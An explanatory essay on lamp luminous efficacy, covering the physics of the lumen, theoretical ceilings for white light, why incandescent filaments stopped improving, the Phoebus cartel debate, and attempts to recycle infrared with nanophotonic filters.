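# Lighting efficacy from incandescent lamps to LEDs: limits of a method and limits of the job itself

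## What is the most light a watt can give?

Luminous efficacy, the usual measure for comparing lamps, is the visible light a lamp produces for each watt of power it consumes, expressed in lumens per watt (lm/W). A modern candle gives 0.16 lm/W, according to Weisbuch (2018) in *Historical perspective on the physics of artificial lighting*, and electric filament lamps had reached nearly 10 by the 1920s. *LED lighting efficacy* (Pattison, Hansen and Tsao, 2018) compared products from 2016, including an incandescent bulb at 15 lm/W, a compact fluorescent lamp at 70, a fluorescent tube at 108 and a top LED (light-emitting diode) tube at 149, which is more than 900 times the candle's efficacy.

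Incandescent and fluorescent lamps each improved for decades and then nearly stopped improving, and LEDs later raised efficacy further. When progress levels off like this, either one kind of lamp or lighting as a whole may have reached its limit. People now ask much the same question about artificial intelligence, where most leading language models share one underlying design. Lamps are an unusually good case for studying the question because the limit for lighting as a whole can be calculated from physics and the human eye's response to light, once somebody has decided what the light is for.

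### The lumen

A lamp can emit a watt of infrared and leave a room dark, so lumens weight the power at each wavelength by how strongly the eye responds to it. *Principles Governing Photometry* (2019), from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), gives the official table of this response curve, V(λ), in steps of one nanometre (nm). V(λ) peaks at 1 for green light at 555 nm and falls to 0.038 at 450 nm, in the blue, and 0.107 at 650 nm, in the red. At 400 and 700 nm, the customary edges of the visible range, it is below 0.005.

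To get the lumens in a beam, multiply the power at each wavelength by V(λ), add up the results and scale the total by 683:

lumens = 683 × ∫ S(λ) V(λ) dλ

where S(λ) is the power of the light, in watts, per nanometre of wavelength. A watt of pure 555 nm light therefore comes to 683 lumens. A watt at 450 nm comes to 26 and a watt at 650 nm to 73. Lasers make handy test cases, since each emits practically a single wavelength: Murphy (2013), in *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light*, works out 604 lm/W for a common green laser at 532 nm and 160 for the red helium-neon laser at 633 nm.

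The formula also shows why only 555 nm light reaches 683 lumens per watt. The efficacy of a mixture is the average of the efficacies of its wavelengths, weighted by the power at each, so any power at another wavelength brings the average below 683.

The number 683 is a convention, fixed exactly by BIPM's *SI unit* page on the candela (one lumen per unit of solid angle) for radiation with a frequency of 540 × 10¹² hertz, or a wavelength of 555 nm in air. If the lumen were twice as large, 683 would become 341.5 and every lamp's efficacy would halve too. Only the shape of V(λ) comes from biology, and it describes a standard observer looking straight at something in good light. In near darkness other receptors in the eye take over, the peak moves to 507 nm, and the maximum becomes 1,700 lm/W. BIPM also concedes that V(λ) understates the eye's response to blue, and that two lights of different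 colour with the same measured luminance generally do not look equally bright.

### Two places to lose light

A lamp can fall short in two ways. It can fail to turn electricity into light, or it can emit light at wavelengths that the eye hardly registers. Engineers keep these apart by writing luminous efficacy as a product:

luminous efficacy = wall-plug efficiency × luminous efficacy of radiation

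Wall-plug efficiency is the share of the electrical power that leaves the device as light, so it cannot exceed 1. Luminous efficacy of radiation is the number of lumens in each watt of that light, and it depends only on the spectrum. The U.S. Department of Energy's *2022 Solid-State Lighting* (2022) describes it as the overlap between the spectrum and V(λ), times 683. A lamp with a given spectrum can therefore give at most that many lumens per watt of electricity, and it would reach that limit only if it turned all its power into light.

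Pattison and colleagues analyzed a 2016 warm-white LED package (a chip with its phosphor and casing). For each watt of electricity, the blue chip emits 0.66 W of blue light. Phosphors absorb most of that light and re-emit it as green and red, with losses, so the package emits 0.416 W of white light. Weighted by the eye's response, this amounts to 137 lumens. The wall-plug efficiency is thus 41.6%, and the luminous efficacy of radiation is 137 ÷ 0.416, or about 329 lm/W. The product of the two is the package's overall efficacy, 137 lm/W.

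The same paper gives the package an overall efficiency of 33%, which is easily mistaken for wall-plug efficiency. The figure is 137 divided by 414, the efficacy of an ideal white lamp, so it includes the effect of an imperfect spectrum as well as electrical losses. With an ideal spectrum, the same 0.416 W would yield about 172 lumens (the paper prints 175).

Other lamps lose power at different stages. Murphy measured the spectrum of a 16 W compact fluorescent lamp and found 349 lumens per watt of light, slightly more than the LED. But the lamp was rated at only 56 lumens per watt of electricity, which puts its wall-plug efficiency at around 16%. A filament turns nearly all its power into radiation, but most of that is infrared.

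### Why white light has a lower ceiling

Light at 555 nm is unsuitable for general lighting because it is green and makes everything look green or black. White light needs power towards both ends of the visible range, where V(λ) is small, which lowers the average number of lumens per watt across the spectrum.

In *Color Rendering and Luminous Efficacy of White LED Spectra* (2004), Ohno, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, simulated a white source made from three LED colours centred on 457, 540 and 605 nm. A watt of light at those wavelengths gives about 36, 652 and 387 lumens respectively. Mixed in the proportions that make white, the three give 409 lumens per watt. The blue band adds almost no lumens, but the light would not be white without it.

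Broadening the green does not solve this problem. Murphy tried a smooth spectrum shaped roughly like the eye's sensitivity curve, so that little of the light would be wasted. Its efficacy was 488 lm/W, but the light was still plainly green.

The most light a watt can give depends on what counts as white light, which two measures describe. Colour temperature is the temperature, in kelvin (K), of the glowing black body whose colour the lamp most resembles. A black body is an ideal object that absorbs all light falling on it and, when hot, glows with a spectrum that depends only on its temperature. A household filament bulb is near 2,800 K and looks warm; the surface of the Sun is near 5,800 K. The second measure, the colour rendering index, is a score of up to 100 for how faithfully a lamp shows the colours of objects. The calculation works out how far each of eight moderately saturated colour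 samples shifts between the lamp and a reference source of the same colour temperature, converts each shift into a mark out of 100, and averages the marks. A lamp can look perfectly white and still score poorly, because two spectra that look identical to the eye can make a red jumper look quite different.

### Where 251, 300 and 414 come from

Published upper limits on the efficacy of white light range from about 250 to over 400 lm/W, mostly because they assume different spectra.

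A 5,800 K black body, which approximates sunlight, emits 93 lumens per watt of total radiation, and no black body exceeds 96. By Murphy's figures, only 37% of the power at 5,800 K lies between 400 and 700 nm. A lamp that emitted only that part of the spectrum would produce almost as many lumens with 37% of the power, since V(λ) is close to zero outside the range. Its efficacy would be 93 divided by 0.37, or 251 lm/W. This is the usual low figure for the limit, and it applies to a lamp that imitates sunlight across the whole visible band.

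This lamp still wastes power at the edges of its spectrum, since a watt of light at 690 nm yields less than a hundredth of the lumens of a watt at 555 nm. Murphy therefore trimmed the edges further, keeping only wavelengths where V(λ) exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 1% (413 to 687 nm) raises the limit to 274 lm/W, and 2% (422 to 677 nm) raises it to 292 lm/W. At 5% the limit reaches 348 lm/W, but the colour rendering index falls to 69 and the light is too far from the black-body colours to count as white.

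This probably accounts for the figure of 250 to 300 lm/W that sometimes appears in the literature. Murphy cites two papers that give the range without support, and mentions others that show an integral without its limits. A smooth, sunlight-like spectrum with sensible cut-offs would give values in that range.

Murphy also moved the two edges of the spectrum separately and found that cutting red light harms colour less than cutting blue. A 5,800 K spectrum running from 423 to 658 nm reaches 310 lm/W with a colour score of 94, and a 2,800 K spectrum from 422 to 647 nm reaches 369 lm/W with a score of 87. Both still pass as white, which is why Murphy reports an overall range of 250 to 370 lm/W.

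The limits so far assume a continuous spectrum shaped like a black body's, but white light doesn't require one. The eye has three kinds of colour receptor and cannot distinguish a smooth spectrum from a few well-placed narrow bands that stimulate the receptors equally. Using such bands raises the limit again. Pattison and colleagues' figure of 414 lm/W is for a lossless source at 3,000 K with a colour rendering index of 80 and its power in three or four bands, each less than 20 nm wide. Hung and Papamichael (2016), in *Application-Specific Spectral Power Distributions of White Light*, ran a numerical search at 2,856 K and found 421 lm/W for a score of 80 and 410 lm/W for a score of 90.

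| Spectrum | Temperature (K) | Colour rendering index | Lumens per watt of light | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single wavelength, 555 nm | – | – | 683 | BIPM |
| Black body, all wavelengths | 5,800 | 100 | 93 | Murphy |
| Black body, 400–700 nm only | 5,800 | near 100 | 251 | Murphy |
| Black body, 423–658 nm only | 5,800 | 94 | 310 | Murphy |
| Black body, 422–647 nm only | 2,800 | 87 | 369 | Murphy |
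| Three LED bands | 3,300 | 80 | 409 | Ohno |
| Three or four narrow bands | 3,000 | 80 | 414 | Pattison and colleagues |
| Best spectrum found by search | 2,856 | 90 | 410 | Hung and Papamichael |

The figure of 414 is quite firm as an order of magnitude, since separate calculations give values within a few percent of it, but it is less firm as an exact maximum. Moreno and Ramos-Romero (2018), in *Light spectrum for maximum luminous efficacy of radiation and high color quality*, also found that the best spectra consist of separate lines, but reported considerably higher values than earlier work.

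Spectra made of spikes also have practical problems. Murphy cites an earlier four-wavelength design that achieves 408 lm/W with a colour score above 90 when its components are in exact proportion, but its colour rendering becomes unacceptable if their strengths vary by a standard deviation of 10%. When Hung and Papamichael approximated their 410 lm/W optimum with a sixteen-colour LED source, they got 379 lm/W. They add that people's colour vision differs slightly, so a spectrum made of spikes may not look the same to everyone.

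Colour temperature has a fairly small effect on maximum efficacy. For smooth spectra with fixed cut-offs, Murphy's ceiling changes by less than 10% between 2,500 and 8,000 K. Narrow-band spectra give the most light per watt at the warm end. Hung and Papamichael cite a calculation that puts the maximum between 2,400 and 3,000 K for colour scores under 95.

The efficacy lost to good colour is harder to determine, because the colour score itself is unreliable. Hung and Papamichael's figures suggest the loss is small, with the ceiling falling about 4%, from 421 to 404 lm/W, when the score rises from 80 to 90 and deep red improves. Ohno's simulations suggest it can be larger. The 409 lm/W mixture scores 80 but makes strong reds look brown, while a second three-colour mixture with the same score shows reds well but reaches only 359 lm/W. The two mixtures show that a lamp maker can gain 50 lm/W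 by rendering reds badly, without lowering the score. Adding a fourth colour and tuning for the highest score gave 97 at 361 lm/W, though this is not a ceiling, because Ohno was maximising colour and not lumens. Newer measures make it harder to hide poor colour behind a good score. Royer (2019), in *Evaluating tradeoffs between energy efficiency and color rendition*, found that criteria built on them can improve colour quality with a smaller loss of lumens than requiring a higher score on the old index.

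### Method limits and function limits

A *method limit* is the best performance that one way of doing a job can reach. Temperature sets this limit for glowing filaments, and Pattison and colleagues expect a practical maximum of 255 lm/W for white LEDs that rely on phosphors. A *function limit* is the best performance that any way of doing the job can reach, including ways not yet invented. For white light of acceptable colour, it is around 414 lm/W. *Headroom* is the ratio of a limit to the performance reached so far. The 2016 LED package, at 137 lm/W, had a headroom of 1.9 against its method limit and 3.0 against the function limit.

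An *S-curve* is the path that performance often takes on its way to a ceiling: slow at first, then fast, then flattening out. The usual formula is the logistic function,

P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

in which L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness and t₀ is the moment of fastest growth, when performance stands at half of L. Pattison and colleagues drew curves of this kind through the records for several LED colours. For the single-colour LEDs they did not read the ceiling off the data. They assumed a long-term efficiency of about 86% and fitted the curve up to it. The L in such a fit is a method limit, and a lamp can flatten against it with plenty of headroom left under the function limit.

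### What counts as the job

The function limit depends on how the job is described. If the job is to produce lumens of any colour, the limit is 683 lm/W. If the light only has to look white, however it shows the colours of objects, two single wavelengths are enough and the limit is roughly 500 lm/W at the colour of a filament bulb. With a required colour rendering index of 80, the limit is about 414 lm/W. For a full, smooth spectrum from 400 to 700 nm at warm white, it is 253 lm/W by Ohno's calculation.

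The same 137 lm/W package therefore has a headroom of 5.0 under the first description and 1.8 under the last. Somebody who took 250 lm/W as the limit for all white light would wrongly conclude that phosphor LEDs and lighting itself would reach their limits together. The 250 lm/W limit applies only if the spectrum must be smooth, which few lamp buyers have ever required.

A more radical objection is that lumens are the wrong thing to count. Bodrogi, Vinh and Khanh (2026) make this case in *Considering the benefits of lighting by the development of efficiency requirements*, written for the German Environment Agency. They argue that V(λ) leaves out the eye's short-wavelength receptors, the rods used in dim light, and the retinal cells that help set the body clock, and that rules based on lumens per watt alone could drive useful lamps off the market. They propose grading lamps on the colour rendering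 index and on an efficiency figure that adds brightness, visual performance and the effect on the body clock to the conventional lumens.

When the team applied the scheme to 304 products, all the ordinary incandescent lamps fell in the bottom grade, compact fluorescents in the bottom two, and 14 high-quality LEDs in the top grade. Ranking the lamp types by lumens per watt gives much the same order. But the team set the grade boundaries so that a chosen number of products fell into each grade, so the grades compare existing lamps with one another and don't give an upper limit for the broader job.

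The maximum efficacy can be calculated for some narrower jobs. Hung and Papamichael looked for a night-light spectrum that disturbs the body clock as little as possible, and found one with 401 lm/W and a colour score of only 50. For rooms where chip makers work with light-sensitive coatings, and lamps must emit nothing below 500 nm, their best spectrum had 366 lm/W.

Growers rate lamps by photons per joule rather than by brightness to the human eye. Among the photons that plants use well, red ones take the least energy. Pattison and colleagues found that, by this measure, a simple mixture of red and blue LEDs was already far ahead of phosphor-based white LEDs, although the phosphor type was better for human eyes.

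The U.S. Department of Energy also defines the job more broadly, as providing suitable light where and when someone needs it. A sensor that dims the lamps in an empty room saves energy without changing their lumens per watt.

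## Why did incandescent lamps stop improving?

An incandescent lamp passes a current through a thin wire, the filament, until the wire glows. The share of the power that comes out as visible light depends mainly on the filament's temperature, so for about a century lamp makers looked for ways to run filaments hotter without destroying them. According to Weisbuch, they raised efficacy roughly tenfold between the carbon lamps of the 1880s and the tungsten lamps of the 1920s. Progress then slowed, and at the end of the twentieth century an ordinary 60 W household bulb still gave only 14.5 lm/W (MacIsaac, Kanner and Anderson, 1999, *Basic Physics of the Incandescent Lamp (Lightbulb)*).

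### The light of a hot body

A filament is close enough to a black body for Planck's law to give a first estimate of its ceiling. The law gives the power that each square metre of a black body at temperature T radiates at each wavelength:

M(λ, T) = (2πhc² / λ⁵) × 1 / (e^(hc/λkT) − 1)

where h is Planck's constant, c the speed of light and k Boltzmann's constant. Over all wavelengths the power adds up to σT⁴, with σ equal to 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The efficacy of the black body is its lumens divided by that total:

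efficacy = 683 × ∫ V(λ) M(λ, T) dλ / (σT⁴)

For a household filament at 2,800 K, Murphy gets 15 lm/W from this integral, with only 6% of the power between 400 and 700 nm and nearly all the rest in the infrared. The integral gives 21 lm/W at 3,000 K and 44 lm/W at 3,695 K, where tungsten melts. Going from 2,800 to 3,000 K raises the temperature by 7% but the efficacy by nearly 40%, because the spectrum of a hotter body shifts from the infrared towards the visible.

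A black body's efficacy rises with temperature up to about 6,600 K. Above that, the body loses more to the ultraviolet than it gains in the visible. The peak can be estimated from the share of power emitted at one wavelength, which is proportional to 1 / [T⁴(eˣ − 1)], where x = hc/λkT. Setting the derivative with respect to temperature to zero gives x / (1 − e⁻ˣ) = 4, so x is about 3.92, which corresponds to about 6,600 K for light at 555 nm. Murphy's full calculation puts the maximum of 96 lm/W at 6,640 K. *Light production metrics of radiation sources* (Tannous, 2013) uses a simple formula for the eye's response instead of the official table and finds about 95 lm/W near 7,000 K.

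Even if a black-body filament could withstand any temperature, it would give less light per watt than the 108 lm/W fluorescent tube of 2016. No known solid remains solid at 6,600 K, the temperature at which a black body gives the most light per watt.

Tungsten gives somewhat more light per watt than a black body at the same temperature because its emissivity, the fraction of a black body's radiation that it emits, is higher in the visible than in the infrared. *Combined selective emitter and filter for high performance incandescent lighting* (Leroy, Bhatia and colleagues, 2017) puts the emissivity of hot tungsten at 0.42 in the visible. The same group's conference paper, *High performance incandescent lighting using a selective emitter and nanophotonic filters* (2017), puts it at only about 0.3 in the infrared. Tungsten's efficacy is therefore higher by a factor of about 0.42 ÷ 0.3, or 1.4,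 which raises the black body's 21 lm/W at 3,000 K to 29 lm/W. This agrees with the group's own result for bare tungsten. Murphy notes that a tungsten filament reaches 15 lm/W at only about 2,500 K.

Tungsten's advantage over a black body shrinks as the metal gets hotter. At tungsten's melting point, MacIsaac and colleagues give 52 lm/W for tungsten and 44 for the black body. The 52 lm/W figure is the method limit for a bare tungsten filament. After manufacturers had refined it for over a hundred years, the household bulb still reached only 14.5 lm/W, so the limit was 3.6 times higher.

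### Why the filament can't go near its melting point

Tungsten evaporates from a hot filament well below its melting point. MacIsaac and colleagues put the highest useful filament temperature at about 3,000 K, nearly 700 K below melting, and say that a standard bulb can hardly average more than 2,900 K. The lost metal settles on the glass and blackens it, while the wire thins unevenly. A thin spot has a higher electrical resistance, so it runs hotter, evaporates faster and becomes thinner still. RP Photonics' *Incandescent lamps* notes that even a slight flaw in a new filament can substantially shorten a lamp's life through this process. A lamp usually fails within a second of being switched on, because a cold filament draws about ten times its normal current and the surge breaks the weakened wire.

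The rate of evaporation rises steeply with temperature, roughly as e^(−Q/RT), where R is the gas constant and Q is the energy needed to free a mole of atoms from the solid, about 850 kJ for tungsten. Between 2,800 and 2,900 K, the rate therefore increases by a factor of about 3.5, while the efficacy of a black body increases by only 18%. Lamp makers could always have got more light per watt by running the filament hotter, but it would have evaporated much faster.

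### From carbon to halogen

The sequence of filament materials shows that evaporation, rather than melting, limited how hot a filament could run. Carbon stays solid at higher temperatures than any metal. Lamptech's *Operating Principle* gives the temperature at which carbon turns to vapour as 3,825 °C, and the melting points of osmium and tantalum as 3,033 °C and 3,017 °C. Yet both metals replaced carbon and improved efficacy, because they evaporate much more slowly at any given temperature and so could run hotter for the same life. Tungsten, which melts at 3,417 °C, evaporates more slowly still.

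| Step | In production from | What changed | Typical efficacy (lm/W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon in a vacuum | 1880s | – | 1 to 3 |
| Osmium | 1906 | Slower evaporation than carbon | 5.5 |
| Tantalum | 1907 | Slower evaporation than carbon | 7 |
| Tungsten in a vacuum | 1907 | Slower evaporation again, higher melting point | 10 |
| Gas filling | 1913 | Gas holds back evaporating atoms | 12 |
| Coiled coil | 1930s | Filament loses less heat to the gas | 15 |
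| Halogen cycle | 1960s | Bulb stays clean, filament runs hotter | 15 to 20 |

The first tungsten lamps had fragile filaments of pressed powder, which makers soon replaced with drawn wire. Use of carbon lamps then fell quickly. NIST (1922), then called the Bureau of Standards, left carbon lamps out of its purchasing specification for the US government because it expected the government to buy very few.

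There was no better metal to replace tungsten. MacIsaac and colleagues mention carbides and nitrides that melt at higher temperatures and evaporate more slowly, but these are brittle and tend to break up when very hot. The later steps in the table all keep the tungsten wire and change what surrounds it.

In a vacuum, a tungsten atom that leaves the filament flies straight to the glass. In argon it collides with gas atoms, and many tungsten atoms return to the wire, so the filament can run hotter for the same life. But the gas also carries heat away. In the 1920s a 50 W gas-filled lamp had a colour temperature about 200 K higher than a 60 W vacuum lamp, yet both gave about 10 lm/W. Only larger lamps gained efficacy, because their thicker wire lost proportionally less heat. A 100 W gas-filled lamp gave 12.9 lm/W and a 1,000 W lamp gave 20 lm/W. Makers kept using a vacuum for bulbs under 25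 W.

Coiling the filament reduced the heat loss. A still layer of gas surrounds a hot filament, and the heat that escapes through it depends much more on the filament's length than on its thickness, so a short, thick coil loses less than a long, thin wire. MacIsaac and colleagues describe a standard 60 W filament that starts as a wire 53.3 cm long and 0.046 mm thick. The factory winds it into a coil of 1,130 turns, 8.3 cm long, then winds that coil into another 2 cm long.

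Most of the power a modern incandescent bulb wastes is infrared radiation from the filament, so reducing its other heat losses could improve efficacy only slightly. Lamptech calculates that a modern 100 W bulb emits 83% of its power as infrared and about 5% as visible light, and loses 12% as heat through the gas, glass and base, for an overall efficacy of 13.4 lm/W. Eliminating the 12% loss entirely would have raised the same filament's efficacy to 13.4 ÷ 0.88, or about 15 lm/W.

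A halogen lamp returns evaporated tungsten to the area around the filament. A trace of iodine or bromine combines with tungsten near the bulb wall, and the compound drifts back and breaks up near the hot filament, leaving its tungsten there. Because the wall stays clean, makers can use a small, strong envelope of fused silica filled with gas at about five atmospheres, which slows evaporation further. According to Weisbuch, the filament can run about 200 °C hotter, and halogen lamps produce 15 to 20 lm/W and last an average of 3,000 hours, compared with 1,000 for ordinary bulbs.

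Sources disagree about how the halogen helps. Weisbuch describes a self-repairing filament, in which tungsten returns to the hottest and thinnest place. MacIsaac and colleagues say that iodine and bromine do not return it there, and that only fluorine could, but nobody can yet control fluorine safely in a lamp. Their account is more specific. If it is right, a halogen filament still fails at its thin spots, and the benefit comes mostly from clean glass and dense gas. Either way, the lamp stays well below 52 lm/W.

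### What a shorter life buys

Running a lamp above its rated voltage makes it brighter, more efficient and much shorter-lived. Engineers describe the trade with power laws, and Barbrow and Meyer (1933), in *Electric lamps. Characteristic equations of vacuum and gas-filled tungstenfilament lamps*, worked out equations of this kind for the US Bureau of Standards. A common modern set for gas-filled lamps is:

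- light ∝ V^3.4
- power ∝ V^1.55
- efficacy ∝ V^1.85
- life ∝ V^(−13)

Here V is the voltage, and the efficacy exponent is the light-output exponent minus the power exponent. The life exponent is the least certain of them, with values from about 12 to 16 in use.

At 10% above the rated voltage, a bulb gives 38% more light for 16% more power, so its efficacy rises by 19%. Its life falls from 1,000 hours to about 290, or to about 220 if life is inversely proportional to the 16th power of voltage.

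Combining the last two laws eliminates voltage and leaves life proportional to efficacy to the power of −7. The physics of evaporation gives nearly the same exponent. Near 2,800 K, the evaporation rate varies as about the 36th power of temperature and black-body efficacy as a little under the 5th, so the ratio of the exponents is between 7 and 8. The match is only rough, because a lamp fails at a hot spot rather than after losing a fixed amount of metal, but it suggests that the exponent comes from the tungsten rather than from design habits.

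For a 60 W bulb that gives 14.5 lm/W over 1,000 hours, the rule implies:

| Life (hours) | Efficacy (lm/W) |
|---|---|
| 2,500 | 12.7 |
| 2,000 | 13.1 |
| 1,500 | 13.7 |
| 1,000 | 14.5 |
| 500 | 16.0 |
| 100 | 20.1 |
| 10 | 28.0 |

By this rule, halving a lamp's life raises its efficacy by about 10%. A household bulb that lasted a hundred hours would have given 20 lm/W, and one that lasted ten hours would have approached the efficacy of bare tungsten at 3,000 K. At 52 lm/W the rule gives a life of about eight minutes, though it cannot be trusted so far from the conditions engineers fitted it to. According to MacIsaac and colleagues, studio flood lamps on the market reached 33 lm/W. Photographers could put up with frequent replacement, and a thick filament in a powerful lamp can lose more metal before it breaks.

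The same exponent can be used to find the cheapest life for a bulb. For a fixed amount of light, a longer-lived bulb needs replacing less often but uses more electricity, in proportion to life^(1/7). The total cost is lowest when the electricity used over the bulb's life costs seven times as much as the bulb. A 60 W bulb uses 60 kilowatt-hours in 1,000 hours, which costs $6 at 10 cents each, so 1,000 hours is the best life for a bulb that costs about 86 cents. For a 50-cent bulb, the best life is nearer 600 hours. The best life is longer if electricity is cheaper or the lamp is hard to reach. A forum post called *Incandescent Light Bulb Lifetime* makes the same case from experience, and adds that 2,500-hour bulbs were sold for awkward places but few people bought them.

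### Did a cartel choose the plateau?

A rival explanation is that lamp makers stopped progress themselves. In the mid-1920s the leading manufacturers, including Osram, Philips and associates of General Electric, formed a cartel called Phoebus that divided up the world market. It fixed the life of a household bulb at 1,000 hours and fined members whose bulbs lasted too long. By the usual account, bulbs had previously lasted 1,500 to 2,000 hours.

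There is good evidence that lamp makers set bulb lives partly with profit in mind. Conversable Economist's *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* (2014) summarises the historian Markus Krajewski's research in the records of the Phoebus cartel. When one member introduced longer-lasting bulbs for higher voltages, Anton Philips, head of the Dutch company Philips, complained to General Electric that this was having a "most detrimental influence on the total turnover of the Phoebus Parties". General Electric also worked on a flashlight bulb that would fail at about the time its batteries ran out. A US court later found that General Electric had broken antitrust law. According to the encyclopedia article *Phoebus cartel*, the court based its judgment partly on the company's attention to profit in setting bulb lives.

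*Monograph of the electrical industry* lists the official aims of the makers' agreement, which included a standard quality of lamp and greater technical efficiency, with an unlimited exchange of inventions between members. A cartel's official aims are weak evidence in its defence. But Britain's Monopolies and Restrictive Practices Commission, which had good reason to be suspicious, did not accept the charge against the makers in its 1951 *Report on the supply of electric lamps*. The Commission said that no single lamp life could suit every user, and reported the makers' view that 1,000 hours was the best compromise.

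The Commission found that firms supplying about 60% of British lamps operated arrangements that restricted competition, as the minister told Parliament on the day of publication (Hansard, 1951). Some economists later thought the Commission was too ready, in this case and others, to believe that cartels help innovation.

An older copy of *Phoebus cartel* also quotes the Commission's statement that makers had already designed general-purpose lamps for at least 1,000 hours on average before the agreement. If so, Phoebus kept the existing design life instead of cutting it by a third or a half. The 1,000-hour life was not universal, since Klipstein's *Characteristics of Incandescent Lamps* uses as its reference an American 100 W bulb designed for 750 hours.

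None of this needs to be settled to explain why efficacy stopped improving, because the cartel's limit on bulb life raised efficacy. Shortening a bulb's life from 2,000 hours to 1,000 raises its efficacy by about 10%. Phoebus may well have cheated its customers over replacements, but it also gave them slightly more light per watt. Changes in bulb life could account for at most the difference between neighbouring rows of the table above, whereas the move from carbon to tungsten had increased efficacy several-fold.

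Members of the Phoebus cartel may also have had little reason to invent anything because they shared all their inventions. This subtler version of the cartel explanation is harder to rule out, but the coiled coil arrived in the 1930s, while the cartel was running. The cartel collapsed with the Second World War, and sixty years later the 60 W bulb that MacIsaac and colleagues describe still had a rated life of 1,000 hours and gave 14.5 lm/W. Competitors with no obligation to Phoebus had decades to sell something much better on the same principle, and the halogen lamp was the best they managed at scale.

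### Sending the infrared back

All these lamps had a bare filament, which let infrared escape. The limit of 52 lm/W depends on this loss. A hot body that retained its infrared and released only visible light would need far less power to stay hot.

One way to reduce infrared losses is to use a material that emits little infrared, now called a selective emitter. Gas lighting had a working example by 1891 in Carl Auer von Welsbach's mantle, a mesh of thorium oxide with 1 to 2% cerium oxide that glows when heated by a gas flame. By Kirchhoff's law, a surface emits well only at the wavelengths where it absorbs well. Thorium oxide is nearly transparent to infrared, so it radiates little there, while the cerium absorbs and therefore emits visible light. Because the mesh loses so little heat as infrared, a modest amount of gas keeps it close to the temperature of the flame. Weisbuch credits the mantle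 with raising the efficacy of gas lighting fivefold, to 2.2 lm/W, and reports that factories were making 300 million a year by 1913. The mantle kept gas in competition with electric lamps for decades.

The other way is to surround the filament with a mirror that reflects infrared and passes visible light. The reflected infrared heats the filament, so it needs less electricity. An inventor patented this idea in 1912, before gas-filled bulbs were on sale. Later engineers tried silver films and stacks of thin transparent layers on spherical, cylindrical and ellipsoidal bulbs, and manufacturers sold halogen lamps with infrared-reflecting coatings. Leroy and colleagues considered the best earlier attempt to be a lamp from around 1981 that used 51% less energy than an ordinary bulb. They put its luminous efficiency (efficacy as a percentage of 683 lm/W) at 4 to 5%, or about 27 to 34 lm/W.

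General Electric tried again in the 2000s. In 2007 it announced a high-efficiency incandescent lamp that would start at about 30 lm/W and eventually reach about twice that. The following year it dropped the project to concentrate on LEDs.

The most ambitious attempt came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Ilic, Bermel and colleagues designed a filter for a plain tungsten filament at 3,000 K (*Tailoring high-temperature radiation and the resurrection of the incandescent source*, 2016). Leroy and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, describe the filter as 90 alternating layers of tantalum oxide and silica on a plate of fused silica. Each boundary between layers reflects a little light. The designers chose the layer thicknesses so that these reflections reinforce one another in the infrared and cancel in the visible, over a wide range of angles because a filament radiates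 in all directions. They calculated that a lamp with a flat filament between two flat filters could reach a luminous efficiency of about 40%, or about 270 lm/W.

MIT's *A Nanophotonic Comeback for Incandescent Bulbs?* reports that the prototype reached a luminous efficiency of 6.6%. That is 45 lm/W, three times the efficacy of an ordinary bulb and as good as some of the fluorescent and LED lamps then on sale. Bare tungsten at its melting point would give 52 lm/W, but the prototype ran below that temperature. One of its designers, Marin Soljačić, said in the same article that people should be buying LEDs, and that the real contribution was the control of heat radiation.

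### Why 40% became 6.6%

Leroy and colleagues calculated how much efficiency a lamp loses when some of the filament's radiation misses the filter. They considered a tungsten filament at 2,800 K and a perfect filter, which reflects all the infrared and passes all the visible light. If the filter catches every ray, the lamp reaches a luminous efficiency of 39.6%, the value for a 2,800 K black body cut off at 400 and 700 nm. This equals 270 lm/W, slightly above the 253 lm/W that Ohno calculated for a smooth warm-white spectrum, probably because the group used a newer curve for the eye's response. If 5% of the rays miss the filter and leave through the gap at the side, the lamp reaches only 10.1%, or 69 lm/W.

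A 5% leak wastes so much energy because tungsten absorbs infrared poorly. Its low emissivity helps a bare filament, but by Kirchhoff's law it also means low absorptivity. The filament absorbs only about 30% of the infrared that returns to it and reflects the rest, which crosses the gap again and has another chance to escape. Even with a perfect filter and no gap, it takes more than 16 reflections between the two surfaces before the filament has absorbed 95% of the infrared. At 10.1%, the lamp still loses about three watts of infrared for every watt of visible light.

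It is difficult to place the filter close enough to the filament. To catch more than 95% of the rays from a 6 by 10 mm filament, the filter must be less than about a tenth of a millimetre away, and a hot filament sags. A closer filter also gets hotter, because it absorbs a little of the radiation passing through it. Leroy and colleagues estimated that their filter had to stay below 800 °C to last. With that limit, they expected plain tungsten at up to 3,000 K to reach an efficiency of at most 4.8%, compared with 4.2% without a filter.

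Evaporation is a worse problem in the flat lamp than in an ordinary bulb, where the lost tungsten spreads over a large glass surface. The flat lamp's filter is about the same size as its filament, so the metal collects on an area roughly a hundred times smaller relative to the filament. A layer 8 nanometres thick cuts the light passing through by 67%, and in a vacuum at high temperature it forms in minutes. Argon slows the buildup, but not enough for the lamp to last as long as an ordinary bulb, and the gas also carries heat to the filter.

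The group proposes combining the mirror with a selective emitter. If the filament emitted visible light as well as a black body and infrared as poorly as tungsten, the efficiency of their model lamp, with a leaky gap and an imperfect filter, would rise from 6.5% to 12.5%. In their experiment, they coated tungsten with 55 nm of hafnium oxide, which nearly doubled its visible emission at about 2,100 K for 5% more power. Filters cut the energy used per lumen by up to 50% with an uncoated filament and up to 67% with the coated one.

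A saving of 67% triples the efficacy, but the team ran these tests at about 2,000 to 2,200 K, where bare tungsten gives only roughly 3 to 6 lm/W. The improved lamp was therefore at best about level with a household bulb. It could not run hotter because the coating turned grainy after a day at 1,800 K and deteriorated within a minute at 2,850 K. Leroy and colleagues calculate that the best emitters and filters in the literature could together match commercial LEDs, even at temperatures well below those of ordinary bulbs. That calculation assumes that only 1% of the rays miss the filter and leaves out heat lost through the gas and the wires.

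In *Optimized aperiodic broadband thermal emitters for use as light bulb filaments*, Granier, Lorenzo and colleagues (2016) changed the emitter without adding a mirror. They designed stacks of tungsten with air or silicon carbide that would nearly double the visible emission and cut a bulb's power use by nearly half. Halving the power of a 14.5 lm/W bulb for the same light output would give 29 lm/W. Any such structure would have to keep its fine layers intact at temperatures where plain tungsten already evaporates, and the hafnium oxide coating is not an encouraging precedent.

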